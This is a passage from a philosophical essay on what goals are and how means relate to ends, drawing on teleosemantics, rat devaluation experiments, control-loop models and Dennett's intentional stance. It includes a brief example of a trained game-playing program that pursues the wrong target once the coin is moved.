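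Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates the problem of distinguishing links in a causal chain, such as the light and the fly, from that of distinguishing properties of the same thing, such as being a fly and being nutritious. Artiga thinks Millikan's approach solves the first problem, because light does not feed anything, but leaves the second unsolved.

Artiga's example is a set of neurons that help dragonflies catch about 95 per cent of the prey they pursue. If we assume for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, the success of a hunt depends on the prey being a mosquito and on its being small, winged, nutritious and free of poison. Artiga proposes that the neurons' state represents whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, but being nutritious does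 not explain why it has wings. So the state represents a mosquito. By the same reasoning, honeybees that collect water to cool their hive represent it as water, because being water explains why it is liquid and why it cools the hive as it evaporates.

Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Artiga accepts that the state then represents a mosquito, an aphid, a leafhopper or another of these insects, which is not a neat result. His proposal works well for the ant, because the fact that a place is the nest explains why it contains shade and other ants. But Artiga did not design it to settle whether the ant's goal is to reach the nest or to reproduce later, and he says that desires may require changes to the theory.

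The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined a case in which the choice matters more. Animals called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them out of the valley, where predators called snorf hunt at dawn. It seems obvious that the kimu want to see red, but on Millikan's theory the state represents an absence of snorf. Pietroski pointed out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

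Millikan accepted this result. Carolyn Price defended it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at flowers. But people climb hills for the view, and a wish to avoid snorf would not explain why a kimu walks up to the flag. Neander's theory more plausibly implies that the state represents red, but it is a theory of perception, so it does not show that the kimu want to see red.

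One could also accept that some contents are indefinite. Bergman's *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* argues that this would not be a disaster for teleosemantics, and compares it to the vagueness of ordinary words. This seems right for an ant, since it matters little whether its goal is the nest or the place with shade and other ants. It is much harder to accept for people, because someone can want sex and definitely not want children, although selection may have favoured the desire largely because it led to children.

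### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a freak accident in a swamp produced an exact physical copy of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman would walk and talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But no process of selection gave Swampman's brain states functions, so on the usual versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs or desires. On these versions, he could cross a room, step round a chair and pick up a glass of water without having the goal of drinking.

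Dretske thought that people should distrust their intuitions about such cases. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that produces a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of petrol. Nobody designed this gauge to measure petrol, so it has not failed to do anything, even though people may be inclined to call it broken.

Another reply compares representation with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical structure would not be water, even if people had called it water before they knew any chemistry. Millikan and Neander argued that selection might similarly be the hidden nature of representation. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, claims that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection". Papineau (2022) also argues that histories of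 selection are part of the nature of mental representation, and replies to Schulte, who had disputed this.

The comparison shows only that teleosemantics could be true even if it conflicts with intuition. Chemists identify water with H₂O because its molecular structure explains how water behaves. History explains how Davidson came to have a brain like his, but the present structure of that brain explains how he steps round the chair, and Swampman's brain has the same structure. Someone studying how purposeful behaviour works has good reason to group the two together, though a biologist studying why such behaviour is common has good reason to separate them.

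*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post written with AI safety in mind, treats the question as a choice between optimisation in a system's history and optimisation in its structure. But if a structure works badly, we can't tell from the structure alone what it was supposed to do, and teleosemantics appealed to history to explain mistakes.

Swampman also raises a question about consciousness. If what a person feels depends only on the present state of the brain, it would seem to Swampman that he was seeing something red whenever it seemed so to Davidson. It is hard to see how it could if none of Swampman's states represented anything. Dretske therefore denied that consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain. Goals raise a similar difficulty, because Swampman would apparently feel thirsty even though none of his states represented a goal.

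### Hutto and Myin's objection

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection can give an animal states that track things and guide its behaviour, but they deny that these states have content. In their view, a frog can target a fly without representing it, and full representation depends on social practices.

Mann and Pain find two demands in this objection. The first is that states with content must be able to be true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that a state does not gain a truth condition just by having the function of correlating with the world. Mann and Pain agree, but answer that Millikan's theory does not depend on correlation. Smoke correlates with fire, but smoke without fire would not be false. The bee's dance is different, because dancers and followers evolved together, and the followers succeed when the dance matches the position of the food. That match is the dance's truth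 condition. Mann and Pain ask what else a truth condition would require, and complain that most critics do not say. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, also replies that existing theories use more than correlation, and accuses Hutto and Myin of applying a stricter standard to simple minds than to language.

The second demand is that a person can represent the same thing in different ways. In Mann and Pain's example, Fred reads that the writer Mark Twain has died and hardly reacts. Later he is upset to hear that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, but he does not know that they were the same man. Goals can differ in this way too, since Fred might have longed to meet Mark Twain while seeing Clemens every day. Mann and Pain argue that a theory can explain such cases without giving the two beliefs different contents. Fred has two mental files for one man, each with its own connections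 to his other beliefs and feelings. They take this idea from Millikan, who calls the files "unicepts".

This seems a reasonable answer, although it relies on a theory of concepts that a supporter of teleosemantics could reject. The objection is also less serious for simple goals than for human thoughts. Hutto and Myin allow that basic minds are directed at things and have functions, so they can succeed or fail. That may be all an ant needs to have its nest as a goal. It would not be enough for scientists looking for an element that does not exist, because there is nothing for them to be directed at.

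### New desires and useless desires

A theory based on past selection has trouble with desires that nobody has had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a desire to dance round a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns and two half cabbages for breasts. It also has trouble with desires that cannot bring about their own satisfaction, such as a desire for rain tomorrow. Other desires, such as the desire to smoke, do lead to their own satisfaction, but evolution did not favour them for that reason. Jaume, in *Indeterminación, inutilidad y abstracción*, argues that teleosemantics cannot explain biologically useless representations or abstract ones.

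The usual answer is that people build new thoughts from old parts. Someone who already has concepts of dancing, trees and carrots can combine them, and only the parts need a suitable history. This would also explain how people can look for a unicorn or an element that does not exist. This answer fits awkwardly with Papineau's account, in which whole desires get their content first. He can say that concepts get their content from their role in ordinary desires and can then form part of strange ones, but he needs a principled reason for treating the two kinds of desire differently. No one yet has a complete account of how people build complicated concepts, such as democracy, from simple ones.

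On Millikan's account, a new thing can also get a function from the mechanism that produces it. An octopus can change its skin to match a background that no octopus has met before. The new pattern has the function of hiding the octopus there because the mechanism that produced it is for hiding octopuses. The ant's record of an unfamiliar spot gets its function in the same way. A new desire may likewise come from a very old capacity to form desires. However, if that capacity exists because it helped people to survive and reproduce, its function does not easily explain a desire to go without food for a political cause.

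### Functions from learning and training

Useless desires are less of a problem if evolution is not the only source of functions. Dretske appealed to conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat what has brought it a reward. Millikan allowed selection among ideas that people copy from one another. Justin Garson suggested that selection may occur even without copying, if some things last longer than others because of what they do, as when a brain keeps some connections between neurons and loses others.

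A desire to smoke could get its function through learning. Nicotine acts on the brain's reward system, so the state that led to one cigarette becomes stronger and leads to the next. Learning keeps the state because it causes smoking, so causing smoking is its function, even if smoking harms the smoker's health. Swampman would have no learned functions at first, but he could begin to acquire them the first time reaching for a glass relieved his thirst.

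Training an artificial neural network resembles learning in some respects. The network's response to an input depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. In reinforcement learning, the program tries various actions, and the training procedure changes the weights to make actions that led to a higher score more likely. This is close to conditioning, so if conditioning can create functions, reinforcement learning probably can too. Other kinds of training are less like selection. The procedure may directly calculate how to change each weight to reduce an error, without comparing rival versions and keeping the best. Even so, the trained weights have their values because of how such values affected past performance. This could be enough to create functions on a theory that defines a thing's function by why it is there, but perhaps not on one that requires competition between variants.

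If training creates functions, they may not match what the engineers wanted. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, even if the engineers miscalculated the score.

It may still be unclear what the goal is. Suppose engineers train a program to play a game in which it scores by touching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the screen. They then move the coin, and the program runs past it to the right-hand end. Touching the coin raised the score during training, so a theory like Millikan's suggests that the program had the coin as its goal and made a mistake. But if nothing in the program ever responded to coins, training cannot have favoured it for responding to them, and a theory like Neander's suggests that it represented only the right-hand end. As with the frog, knowing the system's full history does not settle what the goal is unless we also decide which part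 of that history fixes the content.

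## What physically makes one goal a means to another

An inner state may represent an ant's nest or a frog's food without determining what the animal wants the nest or the food for. The woman who catches a bus to work has two goals, which are connected by her belief that the bus will take her there. Causation alone would not connect them, since walking to the bus stop also wears down her shoes, and that is not why she walks. A lizard or an ant may have no such beliefs, and the woman's belief must itself be a physical state that affects what she does. Scientists and philosophers have looked for the connection between goals in the wiring of control loops, in what an animal has learned, in the history of selection, and in how habits sustain one another.

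### A loop that sets another loop's target

Imagine a lizard on a sandy bank. The ground is 25°C at the shaded end and gets 2 degrees warmer with every metre towards the sun. The lizard's body slowly takes on the temperature of the ground beneath it. Suppose that one feedback loop compares its body temperature T with 35°C and uses the error to set a target position, measured in metres from the shaded end:

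target = 5 + 2(35 − T)

A second loop compares the lizard's position with this target and moves its legs until the two match. At 35°C the target is 5 metres, where the ground is also 35°C, so the lizard stays where it is.

Pushing the lizard a metre towards the sun hardly changes its target position, because the movement loop brings it back before its body has warmed much. A lamp that warms the whole bank by 6 degrees also warms the lizard's body, which moves the target towards the shade. The lizard settles 2.6 metres from the shaded end, at 36.2°C. With the connection between the loops cut beforehand, it would have stayed 5 metres from that end and warmed to 41°C.

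The lizard's position is therefore subordinate to its temperature, because an error in temperature changes the target position, but an error in position leaves the target temperature at 35°C. The movement loop also has to be faster than the temperature loop. If the legs corrected an error in position no faster than the body warmed, the lizard would overshoot and run back and forth before it settled. With these numbers, the movement loop has to be about 18 times as fast to prevent that.

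The control theorist William Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, modelled behaviour with such loops. He detects a loop by disturbing whatever it might control. A sideways force of 1 kilogram would lift a soldier's arm by about 30 degrees if it hung loose, but when the soldier stands at attention it moves only 1 degree, so he must be controlling its position. An officer then orders him to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it follows the helicopter across the sky. The pointing loop moves the arm by changing the target of the loop that holds it still, so it doesn't have to overpower that loop. The higher pointing loop explains why the soldier holds his arm at a certain angle, and the lower loops that control his muscles explain how.

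In Powers's model, the animal inherits the targets at the top of the hierarchy, such as the levels of food and water it needs. The psychologist Hayne Reese objected that the model specifies no source for its targets except at the top, where Powers simply assumes heredity. This objection doesn't apply to the middle of the hierarchy, where each target comes from the loop above, but it is a reasonable complaint about the top.

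A harder problem is that the connection between two loops can outlast its usefulness. Suppose someone reheats the bank so that the shaded end becomes the hot one, with 35°C still in the middle. If the lizard gets slightly too warm, it heads for the end that used to be cool, gets warmer still, and keeps going. Its wiring is the same, but moving no longer controls its temperature. Powers would add a slower process, which he calls reorganisation, that alters the connections when an inherited need goes unmet. A lizard that could learn in this way would eventually turn round, but a lizard that couldn't would have no way to correct the subgoal.

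### Rats that press for food they no longer want

A hungry rat that has earned food by pressing a lever will press it again. It may be pressing in order to get the food, or the food may have strengthened a tendency to press whenever the lever is there. The two are hard to tell apart while the rat still wants the food.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson described a way to separate them. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food by injecting them, after they ate it, with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again without giving them any food. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

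The final test had to be run without food, because if pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without them, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad. The experiment is a version of the dropping test for an animal that cannot explain its reasons.

With more training, rats that have become averse to the food often press as much as rats that still like it. Psychologists call pressing a *goal-directed action* if it depends on the current value of the food, and a *habit* if it does not. About 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021).

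Habits of this kind can look very purposeful. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing the lever after they had become averse to the food, but visited the food tray less often. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press a different lever at each of two signals. The researchers then made some of the rats averse to the sucrose pellets. These rats ate fewer pellets but still pressed the right lever at each signal, as often as the other rats did. They pressed less than the others only when pellets started to arrive again.

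Whether a rat forms a habit depends on more than the amount of training. Anthony Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat forms a habit because it stops experiencing any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Early in training, its rate of pressing varies and the food varies with it, but a well-trained rat presses at a steady rate. Bouton's experiments suggest another cause. In one procedure, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, and about half of the tones brought no pellet. These rats were still pressing for the food after about 1,054 rewarded presses. Other rats, which could earn a pellet during every tone, formed a habit, although the total number of rewards was the same. Bouton's explanation is that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once its result is predictable.

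Some animals keep the connection between a means and its goal even after long training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that, after at least 100 sessions, rats trained to press for alcohol still pressed less if they had just had some. Over time, some rats became less sensitive to having just had alcohol, and others became more sensitive.

A habit can also turn back into a goal-directed action. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food pellets until the pressing became a habit, then made them averse to the pellets. Just before the test, some of the rats were given an unrelated food in their home cages. Those rats pressed less, which suggests that the surprise made their pressing depend again on whether they wanted the pellets. Moving a rat to a different box can have the same effect. Bouton infers that habit learning suppresses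 the connection between pressing and food without erasing it, so a rat can retain the connection even when its behaviour shows no sign of it.

One action can depend on both processes. Butterfill (2022), in *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, points out that rats in Dickinson's research pressed less after devaluation but did not stop. The pressing seems to be partly for the food and partly a habit. He also cites a cinema study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more than people with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. So being a means to an end may be a matter of degree.

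### Hunger, value and the causal link

In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on their pressing in a test without food, unless they have already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. *Motivational control of goal directed action* explains this by proposing that an animal has to learn what a food is worth to it in each state. The finding conflicts with a natural way of combining these experiments with Powers's model, in which a hunger loop sets the target for getting food, as the lizard's temperature loop sets its target position. In that case, a rat should press less as soon as it is less hungry.

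On this explanation, the rat presses to get pellets, which it wants because of what it has learned about them. Hunger changes how much it wants them only through that learning. Hunger can also affect the pressing separately, because signals associated with a food influence an animal according to whether the food suits its current state, even if it has never eaten the food in that state. A simple hierarchy with hunger at the top therefore describes the rat badly, although a more complicated one could include a stored value for each food.

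Dickinson also proposed that a goal-directed action must be sensitive to the causal link between the action and its outcome. If a different action starts to produce the food, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha argues that this requirement is too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which of its actions causes which result. His objection seems right if the requirement is meant to define having a goal at all. But something like Dickinson's requirement is hard to avoid for one goal to be a means to another. The lizard on the reheated bank is sensitive to its temperature, but it keeps using a method that makes things worse.

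### Evolution's end and the animal's own

A biologist might instead say that rats look for food because it helps them survive and reproduce. Biologists often treat an organism as if it were an agent with reproduction as its overall goal and finding food and attracting mates as subgoals. Okasha argues that this makes sense only if the organism has what he calls *unity of purpose*. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single end, the organism's own fitness, so that they do not work against one another.

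This condition sometimes fails. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* have a variant of the X chromosome with genes that destroy any sperm carrying a Y chromosome. Such a variant can spread even if it reduces the number of offspring a male has. Suppose a normal male fathers 100 offspring and passes on his X chromosome to 50 of them. A male with the variant might father only 70, but all of them would be daughters with a copy of it. The variant would gain 20 copies even though the male would have 30 fewer offspring. Destroying the sperm therefore serves the chromosome, although the same fly's courtship serves the fly.

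Okasha's other real example is an ant infected by the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the fluke causes the ant to climb to the top of a blade of grass and clamp its jaws onto it. A sheep is more likely to swallow the ant there, and the fluke must get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Most of the ant's other behaviour, such as looking for food, helps it survive, but the climbing is not a step towards the ant's own reproduction.

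He also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. The gene could spread even though she leaves fewer offspring as a result. Other genes in the mouse would tend to evolve ways to block the killing. Conflicts like these are unusual because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them, such as dividing chromosomes fairly among eggs and sperm.

Unity of purpose makes it reasonable to treat an organism as having a single end, but that end need not be the organism's own. Okasha gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist may say they do this because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha regards this explanation as a metaphor for what selection favoured, because the bee is only following its hormonal impulses and has no such desire.

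The same distinction applies to food. Selection favoured looking for food because animals that ate well left more descendants. The devaluation experiments show that a rat may press a lever because it wants the pellet, but they give no reason to think that it wants the pellet for the sake of descendants. A neutered dog goes on eating, perhaps because it does not know it is sterile, but a woman who knows that she cannot have children still wants her dinner. Her appetite exists because it helped her ancestors reproduce, but she does not eat as a means to reproducing.

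### Ginger ale and the web of habits

Barandiaran and Rama look for the connection in how an animal's activities currently depend on one another. They describe a person or animal as a network of habits and skills that help to keep each other going, much as organs do in the self-maintenance account of function. Each habit grows stronger with use, but they argue that a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, and that a proper standard of success and failure appears only when many habits come to depend on one another.

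Within this network, goals branch into subgoals, and each subgoal is tied to the goal above it by what happens when the subgoal fails. Barandiaran and Rama imagine a party guest who wants ginger ale in a favourite tall glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but any source of either will do. There is no ginger ale in the fridge or the pantry, so the guest gives up on finding it in the house and tries a shop, then a café. If every source failed, the guest would have to give up on ginger ale and find another way to achieve whatever it was for. If it was for feeling at ease in company, an iced tea might also work.

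What someone does after succeeding or failing also helps to distinguish a goal from mere repetition. Someone who keeps knocking on a door may be pursuing a goal, since it can take several knocks to get an answer. A soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty machine gun is not, because the failure doesn't affect what he does next. Success should also affect what someone does next, so a person who has found the glass should stop looking for it and pour the drink.

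Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it there each time. Then, while the infant watches, the adult hides it in place B. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. The mistake is more likely the more often the toy was in A beforehand. Barandiaran and Rama explain it as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. The infant seems to be after the toy, because infants look more at the people around them just after a failed search, and some go straight from A to search in B. Barandiaran and Rama know of this last behaviour only from what experimenters have told them.

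"Instrumental Goals, Fundamental Goals and the Physical Explanation of Purpose" places the maintenance of the whole network at the top of the network, which for a person means maintaining an identity. This is less convincing, because the paper accepts that no single part of the network corresponds to this goal, so nobody pursues it the way the guest pursues ginger ale. The guest would stop looking for the drink if they learned that the café had closed, but probably not if they learned that drinking ginger ale did nothing for their identity. The drink may therefore help to maintain an identity without being a means to it in the sense that matters for the guest's choices. The proposal is also hard to test, because a hunger striker can count as maintaining her identity as a campaigner, and someone who abandons an old life for a monastery can count as maintaining a deeper identity.

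### Subgoals that outlive their ends

People sometimes go on wanting a means after they no longer need it. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this *functional autonomy*. One of his examples is a man who goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a rich banker on land, but he still longs for the sea.

The sailor's longing and the rat's habit both began as means to something else, and the proposals about means and ends classify them differently.

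| What makes something a means | Does the averse rat press as a means to food? | Does the banker want the sea as a means to a living? |
|---|---|---|
| A higher loop sets its target | No, if nothing to do with food still adjusts the pressing | No, if nothing to do with money still adjusts the longing |
| It depends on the value of the end | No | No |
| Selection favoured it for serving the end | Yes, in so far as selection favoured learning that brings food | Yes, in so far as selection favoured learning that meets such needs |
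| It has a place in a network of goals | No, if failing to get food changes nothing | No, but it may help to maintain who he is |

The disagreement about the rat is partly about which question to ask. Selection helps explain why rats can form habits at all, including habits that outlast their use. Whether this rat is pressing for food today depends on whether the food still affects its pressing, and devaluation tests that directly.

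But devaluation cannot distinguish the rat from the banker. It shows that neither still acts for the sake of the old end, but not whether the old means has become a goal in its own right. To find that out, one has to test the means like any other goal. If the banker could not join a crew, he might buy a boat or move to the coast, and he would lose interest in all of these if he came to hate the sea, so the sea is now an end for him, with its own means. If the rat is pressing purely out of habit, it should not look for another lever when the first one jams. For this test, Barandiaran and Rama's attention to what follows failure is more useful than their claim about identity.

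The proposals also differ on the infected ant. If the ant climbed back up after being knocked off the blade, Powers's test would suggest that it was controlling its height, and the climbing would serve whatever set that target. Selection favoured the climbing because it helped flukes reproduce. On Barandiaran and Rama's view, the climbing would not be a means to any goal of the ant's unless it had some place among the ant's other activities. Sensitivity to value gives the same result unless the ant would stop climbing when some outcome lost its appeal. These claims seem compatible, since the ant may have a goal that serves nothing else it wants and exists because it serves the fluke.

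### Are there only relations of power between goals?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that any goals are fundamental. He compares goals with genes. Some genes, such as those that plants need for chlorophyll, hardly ever change because they evolved early and other genes came to depend on them. No genes are evolution's "terminal" genes, though calling these ones terminal would let us predict correctly that other genes would evolve in ways that helped to pass them on. Ngo thinks that human values develop in a similar way. Children start with a few values and find strategies for satisfying them. The strategies become values themselves, which lead to further strategies. He argues that we can describe the result by knowing only which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace.

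This fits the banker well, but other people less so. Many never come to love their jobs, and someone can love an activity the first time they try it, before it has served any other purpose.

The main reply to Ngo is that instrumental goals depend on beliefs, which is why the dropping test works. Someone who eats spinach only for her health will stop if she learns that it isn't healthy, but someone who eats it for the taste doesn't need to believe that it's healthy. If spinach isn't healthy, the first person's goal is also based on a mistake, while liking the taste can't be mistaken in that way.

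Power alone doesn't account for this dependence either. Suppose a man takes a job to support his family, and over the years the job comes to determine when he sees them, where they live and whether they have holidays. The job now has a great deal of power over his family life, but he does not have a family for the sake of the job. Similarly, the fluke has power over the ant's climbing, but none of the fluke's goals belong to the ant.

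Ngo could answer that he means a more specific kind of power, the power of one goal to create another and to end it when it stops helping. Another reply to him compares this to a company, where managers hire people and can dismiss them, though some employees become too entrenched to remove. But power in this sense is very close to the relation between an end and its means. Experimenters can also look for it by changing the value of the end or breaking the causal link and observing what the animal does.

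Ngo's argument is stronger against the idea that a goal's place in the hierarchy is permanent. The rat's pressing can lose its connection with food and regain it after an unexpected meal, and the banker's longing no longer depends on the need that produced it. So a goal can start as a means to another goal, become fundamental, and later stop being fundamental.

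## Whether goals are in the system or in the interpretation

Psychologists who make rats averse to their food assume there is a fact about whether a rat is pressing a lever for food. Some philosophers think such facts depend partly on how people explain and predict the rat's behavior. Daniel Dennett holds the best-known version of this view.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would use the laws of nature to trace what happens in every part of the machine until it prints its move. This would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

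From the *design stance*, the player predicts the computer's move by following the program's instructions and assuming that every part works. Similarly, a typist can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. From the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the computer has the goal of winning and certain information about the board, and predicts that it will make the most rational move. This goes wrong if the program has weaknesses, but Dennett thought it was a person's best hope against the strongest programs of the time, which had become too complex for even their designers to follow.

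He thought it a mistake to worry about whether the computer really wants to win. The predictions are the same whether the player talks about the computer's desires or its "goal-specifications", and the choice of stance is practical.

The intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think that a system is well designed for some end and the other stances are impractical. This helps to distinguish a torpedo from a marble. If we know that a torpedo's goal is to hit a ship, we can predict that it will turn when the ship turns, without knowing how it steers. Saying that a marble's goal is to reach the bottom of a bowl adds nothing to what we can predict from the bowl's shape. But if this is the whole difference, then whether a system has a goal depends on what the person predicting its behavior knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat's circuit can predict what it will do without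 referring to a goal, yet it would be odd if the thermostat lost its goal because she learned how it works.

### Patterns and fictions

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a standard for whether a pattern is real that doesn't depend on who is making the prediction. Dennett imagines a picture with 900 black and white dots that shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a message that describes the bars and lists any exceptions could be much shorter. On this account, a pattern is real if the data has some description more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of it.

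If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, listing them adds only about 90 bits to the description of the bars, because each position takes about ten bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, which still leaves a saving. If half are wrong, the list takes about 900 bits and the pattern is gone.

Someone who has a record of a ship's course could replace most of a record of the torpedo's headings with "it steers towards the ship". This remains true however much an engineer knows about the torpedo. The marble's path also has a short description, its equation of motion, but adding that the marble is trying to reach the bottom of the bowl doesn't shorten that description.

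Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and the comparison applies to goals too. A ring's centre of gravity is a point in the empty space in the middle, but its position is a fact that helps physicists predict how the ring will move. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless to science. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett calls his position "mild realism".

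For Dennett, "the bacterium is after food" is true if the pattern is there, whereas someone who regards goals as useful fictions thinks it is false. People can be wrong about whether the pattern is there, or fail to notice it. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, he held that an alien who could calculate every local physical cause would still miss something real if it never took the higher stances.

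This standard depends only on the record of behaviour, and one record may have several short descriptions that mention different goals. Millhouse (2021) instead proposes measuring how difficult it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be enough to interpret it that way. A long enough program could translate a stone's vibrations into good chess moves, but then the program would be playing chess, not the stone.

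### Seeing goals that are not there

Okasha takes seriously the idea that people project goals onto nature. Mayr and Nagel assumed that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a group whose members share a nature that science can discover, as samples of gold do. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt this. The term "goal-directed" is common in neuroscience and psychology but rare in the rest of biology, where "function" is very common. The processes also differ so much that knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help anyone understand how a salmon finds its home stream. Finally, he cites Louise Barrett's work on evidence that people see purposes where there are none, starting at an early age. Perhaps the processes have nothing in common except that they remind people of someone trying to do something.

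The rarity of the term is weak evidence, since biologists can describe goals without using the word, as Okasha acknowledges. The variety of the processes is also weak evidence, because goals could be objective without forming a natural kind. Things that weigh more than a kilogram have little else in common, and no science studies them as a group, but an object's weight does not depend on how people react to it. The tendency to see too many purposes is a good reason to check such judgements but not to reject them all, just as people who sometimes see faces in clouds can still recognise real faces.

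The *Portia* spider takes detours that look planned but seem to follow a simple rule about horizontal lines. Okasha argues that explaining the detours by the spider's beliefs and desires would make it harder to understand how the spider finds its way. The two explanations can be tested against each other because they predict different behaviour in unusual surroundings. If an experimenter set up horizontal lines that led away from the prey, a spider following the rule should go the wrong way, while one that had planned its route should not. Dennett can therefore agree that the spider doesn't plan. It may still be true that the spider is after its prey, because that describes where its detours usually lead, not how it chooses them.

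Other cases have held up better. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young, and adjusts the act closely to the predator's position and movements. Carolyn Ristau argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the predator away. Scrub jays put off hiding food while other birds are watching. Okasha thinks that some animals probably act on inner representations of goals, since people do and animals have related nervous systems. The ethologist David McFarland argued instead that not even people act on goals, and that natural selection has given them the illusion that they do.

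An experiment can show that a system lacks a goal attributed to it only if the system behaves differently from one that has the goal. Okasha points out that if a system behaved in every respect as though it had a goal, no experiment could show that the goal was not genuine.

### One device, several goals

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, work out what someone could conclude from complete knowledge of a system's behaviour. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else built for an unknown purpose. At each step the robot receives a sensor reading and performs an action, and the theorist knows how it would respond to any sequence of readings. She asks whether these responses are optimal for some goal in some environment.

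They call a goal and environment together a *teleo-environment*. It responds to the robot's actions with new sensor readings and a success-or-failure signal that the robot does not receive. The robot is optimal if no other way of responding would make it more likely to succeed at least once. The environment need not be the real one, because it represents what the robot "believes" about its surroundings.

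Suppose a small device has a sensor that reports whether a lamp is to its left or right, and the device always moves to the reported side. The lamp is equally likely to be on either side, and each trial is one move. The table gives the device's chance of success in five teleo-environments.

| Environment and goal | Move to the reported side | Move to the other side | Always move left |
|---|---|---|---|
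| Food is on the lit side 90% of the time; the goal is food | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A predator is on the dark side 80% of the time; the goal is safety | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The sensor always reports the wrong side; the goal is darkness | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The goal is to move to the side the sensor reports | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Success is certain whatever happens | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No alternative does better than the device in any of these cases, so the theorist could say that the device wants food, safety or even darkness. More observation would not help her choose among these goals, because she already knows everything the device would do.

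The attribution of darkness works because a false belief makes up for the opposite desire. Beliefs and goals are hard to separate in subtler ways too. Suppose an agent's first move has a 0.9 chance of success, but the agent never finds out whether it succeeded. Action A will succeed next if the first move succeeded, and action B will succeed if it failed. The agent needs to succeed only once, so it should choose B. It then behaves as if it were certain that it had failed, although the probability of failure was only 0.1. McGregor and colleagues prove that a theorist can always interpret an optimal agent as updating its beliefs by Bayes's rule, provided that the agent is also interpreted as assuming it has not yet succeeded.

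They also prove that every deterministic system is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment. The theorist only needs to imagine an environment in which any departure from the system's behavior would make success impossible. The goal of moving to the side the sensor reports is of this kind. So finding a goal that fits a system perfectly cannot show that the system is an agent.

Extra constraints would narrow the choice:

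- Requiring the device to do better than every alternative excludes the case in which success is certain.
- Requiring the goal to concern something other than the device's own actions excludes the goal of moving to the reported side. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use this constraint, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.
- Requiring the environment to be the real one excludes darkness, as long as the sensor works.

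If the lit side really had more food and fewer predators, the theorist could still interpret the device's goal as either food or safety. To choose between them, she would need other facts, such as why someone built the device. A more complicated device would also leave her less choice. If it could detect food, and stopped moving towards the lamp once it had eaten, food would fit its behaviour better than safety.

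McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another. This gap is important because Dennett claimed that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer may lie in limits on what a system can remember and compute.

### Two simulated creatures

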